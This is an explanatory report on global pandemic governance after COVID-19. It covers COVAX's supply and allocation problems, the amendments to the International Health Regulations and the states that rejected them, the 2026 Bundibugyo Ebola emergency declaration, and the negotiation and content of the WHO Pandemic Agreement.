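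Accounts differ on how much COVAX's shortage of cash delayed deliveries. Gavi has argued that the shortage held up its deals, but some senior insiders told Cooper and colleagues that no finished deal had to wait for cash. Even after COVAX had substantial funds, it took months to conclude large agreements with several leading manufacturers. The shortage may have mattered most in the spring and early summer of 2020, when the United States was already investing in vaccines and factories while COVAX was still working out its strategy and had hardly any money to commit.

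Rich countries' earlier contracts did more obvious damage. By August 2020, COVAX had a binding agreement with one manufacturer, while the United States had deals with at least six developers for 800 million doses if the vaccines succeeded. Britain ordered more than five doses per person. Even before COVAX's design was final, the United States, the EU, China and Russia had all indicated that they would not buy through it. Its designers had expected rich countries to buy some vaccines on their own, but not so many or so soon.

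Manufacturers had a financial reason to serve these customers first. Cooper and colleagues estimate that COVAX paid $6.75 per dose of Pfizer's vaccine for lower-income countries, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. When supply was short, a dose sold to COVAX instead of a high-income country could bring in about $14 less. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates. Many of the people interviewed believed that manufacturers served COVAX last, but no manufacturer has admitted this, and production problems and liability negotiations also caused delays.

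COVAX had also come to depend on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. The institute, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer, had supplied Gavi for years. In 2020 it agreed to make AstraZeneca's vaccine and, later, Novavax's. Gavi ordered 200 million doses at $3 each and paid half the price in advance, with help from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, so that the institute could expand production for lower-income countries. The institute was due to provide 64 per cent of the doses in COVAX's first three allocation rounds, which covered the first five months of 2021. AstraZeneca was to supply 30 per cent and Pfizer 6 per cent.

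In April 2021, during a deadly second wave of infections, the Indian government halted vaccine exports. Most of what the institute produced that year stayed in India, where health workers gave more than 1.5 billion doses of its vaccines. The expanded factories therefore served a large lower-income population, but countries in Africa and elsewhere didn't get the doses they expected.

Some people had warned of this risk, and UNICEF had already had similar trouble getting protective equipment from India. Cooper and colleagues still consider the choice reasonable, because it's unclear whether anyone else could have supplied as much in early 2021. COVAX signed with six more manufacturers between May and July, but some had no WHO authorisation yet and others delivered slowly.

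Donations filled much of the gap. COVAX's designers had excluded them, partly because of the H1N1 experience, so nobody had prepared procedures for handling them. Rich countries with surplus orders approached Gavi in late 2020, but work on a system for accepting their doses became urgent only in the second quarter of 2021. For each donation, Gavi, the donor and the manufacturer had to agree on terms, including liability. By the end of 2021 donors had given more than 900 million doses, and countries had received 470 million of them.

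Many donations were hard to use. Some doses were close to expiry when they were offered, and countries refused them or had to let them expire. Others came with conditions on where they could go. The plan was to give health ministries three months' notice of a delivery, but this was often impossible. Staff who worked with recipient countries told the evaluators they felt pressure to get donations accepted even where there was little demand. Gavi's staff disagree about how common this pressure was.

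The most valuable donation came from the US government, which arranged in June 2021 for Pfizer to produce 500 million doses specifically for COVAX and doubled the number in September. COVAX paid for some of them and the United States donated the rest. This made supply much more predictable than donations of leftover doses had, although many countries first needed special freezers to store the vaccine.

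The allocation rule made the early shortage worse for the countries that relied on COVAX most. COVAX allocated Britain 270,000 doses for the second quarter of 2021 under Britain's optional contract. By June Britain had given 60 per cent of its people a first dose, while many low-income countries were still below 10 per cent at the end of the year. From September 2021 COVAX took account of countries' other vaccine supplies and gave priority to those with low coverage.

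More doses alone would not have solved the problem. By the end of 2021 COVAX had sent low-income countries enough vaccine to give 22 per cent of their people at least one dose, but only 9 per cent had received one from any source. Some of the doses had only just arrived. Gavi had also expected others, notably the World Bank, to pay for transporting and administering vaccines within countries. When that money was slow to arrive, Gavi's board approved $775 million in June 2021, but little of this reached countries before the end of the year.

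By the time supply was plentiful, fewer people wanted the vaccine. Officials in Senegal told the evaluators that COVAX's doses came after demand had fallen. Gavi reported to its board that donor-funded countries requested 120 million doses in 2023, after first indicating that they would need nearly 550 million. COVAX negotiated its firm orders down from 2.2 billion doses to 1.4 billion. It had been short of cash in 2020 but ended with about $2.5 billion to put to other uses. Gavi's *The transformative power of solidarity* (2023) reports that its board assigned an initial $290 million of this to childhood vaccinations missed during the pandemic.

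### How many deaths it prevented

Gavi commissioned Imperial College London to model the effect of COVAX in donor-funded countries. RTI International reports that the researchers estimated that all COVID-19 vaccines averted 6.5 million deaths there by the end of 2021, of which COVAX doses accounted for 857,000. By the end of 2022, the estimates were 13.3 million and 2.7 million. About two thirds of the benefit credited to COVAX therefore came in 2022, after the period in which it had promised to deliver 2 billion doses.

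Such estimates compare actual deaths with a simulated epidemic, so they depend heavily on the data. Cooper and colleagues summarise a global model by Watson and colleagues (2022). Using official death counts, the model estimated that 18.1 million people would have died in 2021 without vaccination and that vaccines averted 14.4 million deaths. Using excess deaths, which include those that officials never attributed to COVID-19, the estimates rose to 31.4 million and 19.8 million.

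The figure for COVAX also appears to assume that, without the scheme, nobody would have received its doses and nothing would have replaced them. That probably overstates the scheme's effect, because 47 per cent of its doses were donations, some of which donors might have sent directly, and some countries could have bought more for themselves. But the figure may also leave out indirect benefits, such as the extra production in India. RTI's evaluators did not attempt an experimental comparison, and according to annexes published by Gavi, COVAX had no natural counterfactual and one would have been hard to construct.

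Other researchers have estimated how many lives a fairer distribution would have saved. RTI cites Wells and Galvani, who estimate that another 156,900 people would have lived if every country had received enough vaccine for 20 per cent of its population before any country received more, as COVAX intended. With a threshold of 40 per cent, the number rises to 599,300. Moore and colleagues estimate that full sharing between countries would have prevented 1.3 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021. The models differ, so their results can't simply be added or subtracted. It is quite possible that COVAX saved very many lives and that unequal distribution still led to very many deaths.

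### Quick to create, late to deliver

The evidence that COVAX was a fast response to a crisis comes from its first year. In about six months, its founders had created a global purchasing scheme with a fund and two types of contract, and had ordered vaccine. They could move quickly because Gavi already had relationships with donors, manufacturers and health ministries. Gavi also had $187.5 million left over from an earlier fund for pneumococcal vaccine, which donors redirected to COVAX. The legal arrangements for that earlier fund had taken years, and COVAX never gave manufacturers the same kind of binding guarantee.

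Part of the speed came from consulting few people. A small group designed the scheme, mostly with donors and industry, and Gavi's staff deliberately postponed fuller consultation with poorer countries and civil society. Cooper and colleagues think this probably contributed to the designers' excessive optimism about rich countries and manufacturers. It also left many recipient governments feeling that the scheme wasn't theirs, so they were less patient when deliveries were late. The four partner agencies later commissioned RTI's study as their first joint evaluation. The WHO's *Evaluation of the COVAX Facility, COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2026) lists early engagement with countries among its main lessons, along with faster large-scale delivery.

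Critics judge COVAX by when vaccines arrived in large numbers, and on that measure it was late. High-income countries had all given the equivalent of one dose per person by July 2021, but by the end of 2023 low-income countries had given a first dose to only 36.1 per cent of their people. Some critics also think COVAX should have demanded that manufacturers share their technology, a dispute that ran alongside the one over patents at the WTO. Cooper and colleagues doubt COVAX had the bargaining power to impose such conditions.

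Defenders reply that nobody had ever tried to buy and allocate vaccines for the whole world, and that the founders had to invent the scheme during the emergency. The evaluators largely accept this. Both studies are independent, but the organisations under review paid for them, and Cooper, who worked on the first, was also deputy leader of the second. Even so, the evaluators criticise COVAX bluntly. Cooper and colleagues say its weakness in the market was partly "a failure of international solidarity".

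Inexperience explains the confusing allocation rounds, the missing procedures for donations and perhaps the late funding, and a scheme prepared in advance could avoid much of that. It explains the shortage of doses in early 2021 much less well. Self-financing countries that joined COVAX committed to paying for their own orders, or for an option on them, but not to leaving any vaccine for others. That was the hardest promise to make, and governments had agreed quickly on a scheme that left it out. Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could have outbid rich countries even with more money at the start.

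## Amending the International Health Regulations

Governments amended the International Health Regulations (IHR) twice after COVID-19 struck to place new duties on nearly every state, whereas COVAX bound only the governments that signed its contracts. The World Health Assembly adopted the larger set of amendments on 1 June 2024. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) calls this set the first reform of international law made directly in response to the pandemic. These amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, almost five years and eight months after the WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

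### How the opt-out rule works

Under the opt-out rule, silence counts as acceptance, so an amendment can take effect without each government ratifying it. After the Assembly adopts the text, the Director-General formally notifies every party to the IHR. All parties have the same fixed period to object, starting on the day of notification, and a late rejection has no effect.

According to Phelan and Gostin, the drafters of the 1951 regulations deliberately made them quick to amend. They wanted rules that could keep up with medicine and transport, and thought the older system of special conferences and ratifications was too cumbersome.

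A government can reject an amendment and remain bound by the older text, and it can withdraw the rejection at any time. It can also enter a reservation to part of an amendment. The reservation stands unless at least a third of the other parties object within three months. A government that accepts the amendment but needs to change its own laws first can declare this and take up to twelve extra months.

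The rule shortens only the stage after adoption. It does not speed up the negotiations in which states agree on a text.

### The 2022 amendments

In May 2020 the Assembly asked for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. A year later, the review panel concluded that the IHR "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". Expert reviews after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic had mostly recommended that states comply better with the existing rules. COVID-19 shifted attention to the rules themselves, which helped end the long reluctance to amend them.

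The United States made the first broad set of proposals in January 2022, nearly two years after the WHO raised the alarm. At the time, it opposed a separate pandemic treaty. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, credits the United States with starting the process. That May, however, the Assembly's members could agree only on the clauses about timing. They cut the period for rejecting future amendments from eighteen months to ten, and the wait before an amendment takes effect from twenty-four months to twelve.

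The old periods applied to this change too, so it took two years to come into force. It took effect on 31 May 2024, one day before the Assembly adopted the larger package.

| | 2022 amendments | 2024 amendments | 2024 amendments under the old periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 28 May 2022 (day 849) | 1 June 2024 (day 1,584) | 1 June 2024 |
| Notification | 31 May 2022 | 19 September 2024 | 19 September 2024 |
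| Last day to reject | 1 December 2023 | 19 July 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Entry into force | 31 May 2024 (day 1,583) | 19 September 2025 (day 2,059) | 19 September 2026 |
| States that rejected | 4 | 11 | – |

The 2022 amendments brought the larger 2024 package into force a year earlier than the previous rules would have. They did not set a deadline for the Director-General's notification, which begins the waiting period before amendments take effect. That notification came three days after adoption in 2022 and 110 days after adoption in 2024.

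Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected the shorter periods. The Dutch government could not complete its constitutional procedure in time, and New Zealand wanted longer to consider the change. Slovakia objected to the change itself. Its health minister argued that governments would need more time to examine the far-reaching amendments that states were by then negotiating.

### From 300 proposals to one text

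The Assembly of May 2022 also opened a full round of amendments. Sixteen states, four of which acted on behalf of regional groups such as the European Union and the WHO's Africa Region, submitted more than 300 proposals. These would have changed 33 existing articles and added six new ones. An expert committee that included Gostin reviewed them all in four months. A working group of member states then negotiated from November 2022 until the Assembly of May 2024, while separate talks on a pandemic treaty raised many of the same disputes.

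Phelan and Gostin write that the negotiations nearly collapsed before the Assembly adopted a much smaller package by consensus on its final day. States settled the passage on how to oversee compliance last.

Governments agreed on the amendments in two years, which is quick for a text meant to bind 196 parties. But they were revising existing rules, and they reached consensus partly by leaving out the most contentious proposals.

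### What changed

The best-known addition is the pandemic emergency, a level of alarm above the existing PHEIC. The Director-General can declare one only if a PHEIC is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
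- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action.

The amended IHR add a "pandemic emergency" level above the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), partly because of confusion in 2020. When the Director-General described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March, many news outlets reported a formal declaration, although the IHR provided for no such thing. Some governments had put off a full response until then. The new level gives the word "pandemic" a legal meaning but little legal force, because the amendments mostly add "pandemic emergency" wherever the text already mentioned a PHEIC. Its value depends on whether governments react more strongly to it than to a PHEIC.

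The amendments also add equity and solidarity to the principles of the IHR, and for the first time cover access to vaccines, medicines and other health products. During an emergency, the WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access. The Director-General must assess what countries need, use or help set up schemes for allocating products, and support production in more places. Governments must help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources". These provisions would probably have done little about the vaccine shortage of early 2021, since none of them obliges a government to give up doses, limit its own purchases or allow exports.

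Developing countries had asked for a new fund. The amendments instead created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to identify funding gaps, help countries find existing sources of finance and try to raise more. Governments also committed to maintaining or increasing their own spending as necessary, subject to applicable law and available resources.

Other changes are administrative. Each state must name a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations. This role is separate from that of the office that communicates with the WHO, but one body may do both jobs. States must now formally assess whether to report any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. Phelan and Gostin think the old rules would probably have required this anyway. Health certificates may be digital.

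### What states left out

States considered and rejected an "early action alert" for events short of a public health emergency of international concern. The WHO's emergency committee had wanted this kind of alert in January 2020. Experts had warned that more alert levels would fragment the system. Algeria seems to have been unaware of the rejection when it wrote to the WHO in July 2025 to welcome, among other things, an early-warning mechanism that is not in the final text.

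The United States and the European Union wanted a stronger way to check whether states comply. The Assembly instead created a committee of all the parties that can advise and assist but not punish. This was closer to a proposal from the WHO's Africa Region. Phelan and Gostin attribute the outcome to concerns about sovereignty, the wider political climate and the parallel treaty talks.

Several proposals would have limited governments' freedom to impose their own travel and trade measures, which had caused much trouble in 2020. States adopted only one small change, allowing the Director-General to help the governments concerned consult each other. They also left out any duty to share samples or genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and any system for sharing the resulting vaccines, which they were negotiating in the treaty talks.

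Phelan and Gostin accept that these are serious gaps but regard the package as a historic advance, partly for a legal reason. The expert committee had asked whether rules on access to medical products fell within the limited subjects of Article 21 of the WHO Constitution. Phelan and Gostin argue that states confirmed a broad reading of Article 21 by adopting such rules, and that this reading could allow faster lawmaking in future. The precedent is useful, but it is a weak test of the broad reading because the rules require so little of governments that few had reason to challenge them.

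### Eleven rejections

On the day of adoption, 35 WHO members spoke in support of the amendments, five reserved their position and only Slovakia opposed them. By the deadline of 19 July 2025, eleven of the 196 parties had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Brazil, Canada, Germany and the United States had spoken in support at adoption.

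Seven of the eleven rejected the amendments because they had not completed their domestic approval procedures. Germany told the WHO that it "greatly regrets" having to reject them. Germany's constitution requires legislation before the amendments can bind the country, as the Federal Ministry of Health's *Bundestag adopts amendment of the International Health Regulations* explains. In May 2025 the Council of the European Union had invited all member states to accept the amendments, but five rejected them, four for procedural reasons.

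Under the opt-out rule, these countries still had to wait for ratification, and they had to file a formal rejection because they could not finish in time. The 2022 amendments made this more likely by cutting the time available. Germany might have finished within the old eighteen months, but the Dutch case suggests that a longer period would not have helped everyone. The Netherlands had until March 2026 because it had rejected the 2022 amendments, and its government said it could not meet that deadline either.

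Eight countries, including France, Ireland and South Africa, accepted the amendments but asked for an extra twelve months to change their laws. Switzerland and the Holy See accepted with reservations. Switzerland's reservation concerned a duty to build the capacity to address misinformation, which it said it would handle with strict regard for freedom of expression.

The other four rejections look political. Argentina cited legal, institutional and budgetary implications, Israel cited "the continuation of the current circumstances", and Italy's health minister gave no reason.

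The United States announced its rejection of the amendments on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) claimed that the WHO would be able to "order global lockdowns, travel restrictions, or any other measures it sees fit". The amended text does not support this claim, since it defines the WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* confirms that they remain non-binding.

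Other American objections were matters of judgement. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the changes "risk unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy", according to The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*. Kennedy also said that they could enable propaganda and censorship of the kind he believed had occurred during the pandemic, as The Hill's *US rejects amendments to WHO international health regulations* reports. The passage on misinformation gives this worry some basis, but a government could address it through a reservation, as Switzerland did, without rejecting the other amendments.

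The health department was right that the amendments would have bound the United States despite its withdrawal from the WHO, which took effect in January 2026. States outside the organisation can be parties to the IHR, and Phelan and Gostin conclude that leaving the WHO would not by itself end American obligations under them. The older version of the Regulations therefore still applies to the United States.

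Germany appears to be the only one of the eleven to have withdrawn its rejection by the time of WHO's 2026 presentation, *Update from the World Health Organization*. The presentation counts 197 parties, including Palestine, which joined in December 2025, and lists 184 of them under the amended rules. Nine others, including Canada, were under the version without the 2024 amendments, and the four states that had rejected the 2022 amendments were under a still older one. The 2024 amendments were not due to take effect for those four until 19 September 2026, and the Dutch government had already rejected them.

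Having three versions of the IHR in force at once could cause difficulties in a pandemic, because the states outside the 2024 amendments have not accepted the new "pandemic emergency" level of alarm. The practical damage should be limited, since every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC, a category that all the parties recognise.

### The Ebola declaration of May 2026

On 17 May 2026, eight months after the amended rules took effect, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared the first public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) under them. The emergency was an outbreak of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda caused by the Bundibugyo virus, for which there was no approved vaccine or treatment.

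WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that the Congolese province of Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths at the time. Uganda had found two cases in its capital, Kampala, on 15 and 16 May, in travellers from the Congo with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than the confirmed count.

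Tedros made the declaration before convening the emergency committee. In his remarks of 20 May, published by the WHO (2026), he said that no Director-General had done this before and that he had done it because of the need for urgent action. He had first consulted the health ministers of both countries. He also decided that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him on both points.

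In January 2020, by contrast, the declaration had waited a week for a divided committee to meet again.

The amendments probably did not cause the difference. The WHO based the declaration on Article 12(2) of the IHR, which requires the Director-General to consult the affected countries and, if they agree that there is an emergency, to ask the committee for its views on what to recommend. According to Phelan and Gostin, the amendments retained the power to declare a PHEIC. The new text added a second decision, on whether the emergency was also a pandemic emergency, and the WHO decided that this one was not.

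The amendments also did not clearly authorise the new order of events, in which the Director-General declared a PHEIC before receiving the committee's advice. Article 12(4) still lists that advice among the things the Director-General must consider in deciding whether there is a PHEIC. A strict reader could argue that the advice must therefore come first, although the committee agreed two days later, which left little to dispute.

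Other explanations seem at least as good. Tedros had also been Director-General in January 2020, and knew that a divided committee could delay a declaration. Both affected governments cooperated, and the WHO thanked them for their frankness. Ebola was a known danger, and a large epidemic had struck the same part of the Congo in 2018 and 2019, whereas in January 2020 scientists were still learning how COVID-19 spread. The years of negotiation may have encouraged the WHO to act earlier, but one declaration isn't enough evidence to separate that influence from the others.

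The declaration was also fast because one official already had the authority to make it, as in 2020, and had to consult only two governments. The response of other governments is a better test of whether the reforms improved cooperation, and critics have judged that response harshly.

Reza Khabook, a legal researcher at the University of Cologne, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) that the declaration reflected the lessons of COVID-19 while governments repeated its failures. The WHO had advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel and trade. Within days, the United States barred travellers from the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days and linked the measure to the football World Cup. The United States also arranged to build a quarantine site solely for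 Americans on a military base in Kenya, with no role for Kenyan health authorities. A Kenyan court suspended the plan.

Khabook also blames cuts in aid. The United States had cancelled about 80 per cent of the global health awards from its development agency, USAID, and thousands of community health workers who watched for outbreaks lost their jobs. According to Khabook, American officials learned of the epidemic only after it had crossed a border. The European Union sent €15 million and 100 tonnes of supplies, but people coordinating the response still reported shortages.

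The legal criticism rests on Article 43 of the IHR, which allows a state to go beyond the WHO's recommendations only if its measures have a scientific basis and restrict travel no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. Khabook thinks blanket bans risk breaching these conditions, and cites research showing that travel restrictions delay the spread of disease rather than prevent it. A government might reply that delay is useful when there is no vaccine, but it would still have to explain why screening travellers or monitoring exposed people was not enough.

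The American and Canadian rejections of the 2024 amendments make little difference to this dispute, because the older version of Article 43 imposes the same conditions. If the WHO finds a measure unjustified, it may ask the government to reconsider, but the government may refuse. Khabook overstates the rule by writing that the state must revise or remove the measure.

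## Negotiating the Pandemic Agreement, 2021 to 2025

Governments used a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, to address the hardest disputes they had kept out of the International Health Regulations (IHR), including how to share vaccines and what a country should receive in return for samples of a dangerous virus. They negotiated the treaty under Article 19 of the WHO Constitution, so it can bind only the states that accept it.

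### From the first call to a mandate

Charles Michel, then President of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in November 2020. Michel, WHO Director-General Tedros and the leaders of about two dozen countries published a joint call for one on 30 March 2021, fourteen months after the WHO declared COVID-19 a public health emergency of international concern. The signatories included the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and South Africa, but not those of the United States, China or Russia.

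Governments took another eight months to open negotiations. In May 2021 the World Health Assembly agreed only to hold a special session that November to consider a pandemic agreement. On 1 December 2021 the special session, the second in the WHO's history, set up an Intergovernmental Negotiating Body open to all member states, with a deadline to submit its result to the May 2024 Assembly.

The mandate left open what kind of agreement negotiators would produce. According to WHO's *The World Together* (2023), a briefing by the officials who led the talks, negotiators first had to identify the main elements, then consider a working draft by August 2022, and then choose a legal basis. In July 2022 they chose Article 19. They also agreed to keep considering Article 21, which allows regulations that bind every state that doesn't opt out.

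### The drafts and the missed deadline

The first draft of the WHO treaty, known as the zero draft, came out on 1 February 2023, fourteen months after the mandate. It listed twelve terms to define but left eight of the definitions blank, including the one for "pathogen with pandemic potential".

Three months later, on 5 May 2023, the WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency over. More than half of the time between the mandate and the treaty's adoption came after that date.

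Drug companies objected to the waivers of intellectual property rights in a fuller draft of October 2023, while campaigners for access to medicines thought its wording on fairness was vague and weakly enforced (Ravelo, 2023, *Advocates and Big Pharma both unhappy with latest pandemic treaty draft*). A month earlier, Dodwell's *Elusive UN pandemic treaty points to dangerous Covid amnesia* had cited complaints in the *British Medical Journal* that phrases such as "as appropriate" were replacing firm commitments.

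The talks also strained small delegations, which were negotiating the IHR amendments at the same time. Lia Tadesse, a former Ethiopian health minister, recalls in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) that some countries sent 20 to 25 experts, while an African country might have one or two. The 47 countries of the WHO's Africa group therefore pooled their experts and negotiated together.

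On 10 May 2024, seventeen days before the Assembly opened, negotiators were still working line by line through a draft (WHO, 2024). They missed the deadline, and on 1 June the Assembly adopted the IHR amendments and gave the treaty's negotiators up to another year. In July Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador, replaced Roland Driece of the Netherlands as co-chair.

| Stage | Date | Months after the PHEIC | Months after the leaders' call | Months after the mandate |
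|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | 30 March 2021 | 14 | 0 | – |
| Mandate | 1 December 2021 | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Zero draft | 1 February 2023 | 36 | 22 | 14 |
| Fuller draft for negotiation | 30 October 2023 | 45 | 31 | 23 |
| End of the Assembly set as the deadline | 1 June 2024 | 52 | 38 | 30 |
| Agreed text | 16 April 2025 | 63 | 49 | 40 |
| Adoption | 20 May 2025 | 64 | 50 | 42 |

The negotiations took 42 months, a year longer than governments had planned, and governments met the second deadline partly by postponing one of the most important subjects. Only a comparison with other treaties can show whether 42 months is slow.

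### The American withdrawal and the April deal

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO and stop negotiating the treaty. He had also started a withdrawal in July 2020, but President Biden cancelled it in January 2021. A withdrawing member must give a year's notice, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026.

From 17 to 21 February 2025, the negotiators met without the United States for the first time. *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025) describes a long list of unfinished articles, including those on prevention, technology transfer, supply chains and pathogen sharing. The talks followed the principle that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed", which the WHO (2025) draft from that week restated. A government could therefore take back a concession while any other article remained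 open.

The last scheduled session ran from 7 to 11 April, and talks continued into the early morning every night. On the final day delegates worked for more than 24 hours, until about nine on Saturday morning, and settled everything except technology transfer. They met again the following Tuesday and agreed the text at 01:57 on Wednesday 16 April (WHO, 2025).

Several participants think the American withdrawal helped the negotiations. Amprou says in Health Policy Watch's *Mistrust, Trump and Multilateralism* that other governments wanted to preserve the WHO and became more willing to compromise. Umej Bhatia, Singapore's ambassador, thanked "the president of a very big power" for pushing delegates to reach agreement.

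Amprou and Bhatia attribute the final push to a new threat to the WHO, five years after the pandemic began. If they are right, a shock did speed up agreement, though it was a different shock from the one the treaty was about. But diplomats who have just reached an agreement may be inclined to explain it this way, and there are other possible reasons. The Assembly was a month away, governments had already missed one deadline, and they had agreed to leave the details of pathogen sharing to an annex.

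The withdrawal also limited the agreement's reach, because a treaty can't bind a country that has rejected it, and the United States is home to many of the companies that would develop vaccines in the next pandemic. But Matthew Kavanagh, who directs a global health policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested in CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* that the country's absence might be the best available outcome, given the administration's hostility to global public health work.

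### The vote

Governments expected to adopt the agreed text without a vote, but Slovakia then demanded one on the instructions of its prime minister, Robert Fico. Reuters' *World Health Organization Members Vote in Favour of Global Pandemic Agreement* (2025) describes Fico as a COVID-19 vaccine sceptic. He claimed that the treaty violated national sovereignty and interfered with human rights.

A committee of the Assembly approved the treaty on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. According to the Third World Network, a group that follows the talks on behalf of developing countries, another 46 countries were absent. Some others could not vote because they had not paid their dues to the WHO. Adoption required two thirds of the votes cast for or against, so 83 would have been enough. The full Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus the next day.

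Bulgaria, Iran, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia and Slovakia were among the countries that abstained. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) gives some of their reasons, which conflict. Russia worried about sovereignty, and Poland wanted to complete a domestic review first. Iran thought the treaty required too little and regretted that it had no binding commitments on access to medical products and technology. Israel, Italy and the Netherlands rejected the IHR amendments two months later.

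The United States did not take part in the vote. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the Assembly by video that the treaty would "lock in all of the dysfunction of the WHO pandemic response".

### How the text changed

Disputes over technology transfer and over what countries should receive for sharing pathogens changed the text most. The table compares the draft that the WHO circulated on 30 October 2023 with the adopted treaty (WHO, 2025).

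| Subject | October 2023 draft | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property in a pandemic | Governments commit to agreeing on temporary waivers in the relevant organisations | Governments cooperate, as appropriate, on temporary measures they have agreed to in other organisations |
| Royalties on products developed with public money | Governments require patent holders, as appropriate, to waive or manage royalties owed by manufacturers in developing countries | Governments encourage patent holders to forgo royalties or charge reasonable ones |
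| Products for the WHO in a pandemic | At least 20 per cent of production, half of it donated | A target of 20 per cent of production, with at least 10 per cent donated |
| Manufacturers without a contract with the WHO | Governments take steps to require the same benefits from them | No equivalent duty; the article covers "participating" manufacturers |
| Start of the pathogen-sharing system | By 31 May 2025 | No date |

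Technology transfer means giving another manufacturer the knowledge it needs to make a product. A waiver of patent rights removes the threat of a lawsuit, but a company that wants to copy a vaccine usually also needs the original maker's help with the production process. Many developing countries wanted governments to be able to compel that help in a pandemic. Opposing countries insisted that all transfers be voluntary.

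The zero draft leaned towards developing countries because it would have required governments to support temporary waivers. The October draft went further by committing them to agree on such waivers. The final treaty includes no commitment to a waiver, so developing countries got less on this point than either draft offered. The World Trade Organization's long dispute over COVID-19 patents had ended in a narrow decision, and the treaty did not reopen the dispute.

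The remaining dispute was over what the treaty meant by technology transfer "as mutually agreed". Knowledge Ecology International's *Day 3 of WHO INB 13, negotiations on a pandemic agreement* describes an attempt to combine "mutually agreed process" with "mutually agreed terms". The campaign group pointed out that the first phrase appears mainly in agreements on double taxation, arbitration and dispute resolution.

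Negotiators resolved this on 16 April with a footnote. It defines transfers "as mutually agreed" as "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without affecting rights and duties under other international agreements. The definition satisfied the governments that wanted transfers to be voluntary, and it means the treaty gives governments no new power to make companies share their knowledge. The rest of the footnote protects powers that governments already have, such as the right under world trade rules to license a patented product without the owner's consent.

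The dispute over pathogens was about a proposed trade in which countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and manufacturers that used them would provide vaccines, tests and treatments in return. The manufacturers' share was set at 20 per cent of production from the start, as Lincoln Daily News' *Draft WHO pandemic deal pushes for equity to avoid COVID 'failure' repeat* reported in February 2023. The figure was still in the text after more than two years of bargaining, and Greenup and Morich count a fixed share of production among the main demands that developing countries won. But the final text turned the 20 per cent from a minimum into a target and left most of the conditions to an annex that governments had yet to write. Governments adopted the treaty without the system in place, eleven days before the date by which the October draft would have had all of it working.

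In the dispute over preventing pandemics, rich countries pushed for firm duties to watch for diseases that pass from animals to people. This approach is known as One Health because it treats human, animal and environmental health as connected. Geneva Health Files' *Draft Pandemic Agreement Text Does Not Bite the Bullet* quotes a diplomat from a developing country as saying "it is going to be expensive for us". The work also involves officials responsible for farming and wildlife, so health ministries can't do it alone.

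The compromise requires every party to draw up and carry out plans for prevention and surveillance, subject to available resources and national circumstances. Each party must also take the One Health measures "that it considers appropriate". A poor country could therefore justify doing little by citing its budget, and a rich one by saying that it considered no further measures appropriate.

Developing countries also got less on finance than the October draft had offered. That draft referred to a capacity development fund that users of shared pathogens would pay into every year. The final treaty relies instead on the Coordinating Financial Mechanism that the IHR amendments had created. Governments must also work, within their laws and available resources, to raise more money for poorer countries. Annual payments from manufacturers are still possible, because the treaty requires the annex to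 provide for monetary contributions.

### What the treaty would require

Some of the duties are fairly firm. A party would have to monitor its readiness for a pandemic, assess it periodically and report on how it was carrying out the treaty. It would have to strengthen the authority that approves medicines and vaccines. It would also need a policy on the conditions it attaches to public money for pandemic research, so that the resulting products reach developing countries in time. Suggested conditions include affordable prices and licences for other manufacturers, but each government would choose its own.

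The agreement's duties are weakest where cooperation failed in 2020 and 2021. COVAX ran short of vaccine because rich countries never promised to leave any for others. Under Article 14, a party "shall consider" setting aside part of its purchases during a pandemic for countries in difficulty, so a government that considers this and decides against it still complies. Parties "should avoid" stockpiling far more than they need.

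Negotiators also weakened the language on export bans. The zero draft would have committed governments not to interfere unduly with trade in the raw materials for medicines. In the final text, governments only recognise the importance of keeping emergency trade measures "targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary". G20 ministers used the same four adjectives in spring 2020, but India halted vaccine exports a year later.

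The passage on donated products is more practical, and seems to draw on the trouble COVAX had with leftover doses. Donors would have to try to give large, predictable quantities of products with enough shelf life and no conditions on where they go. This is only a duty to try, but it places little burden on donors, and a government could follow it without disadvantaging its own population.

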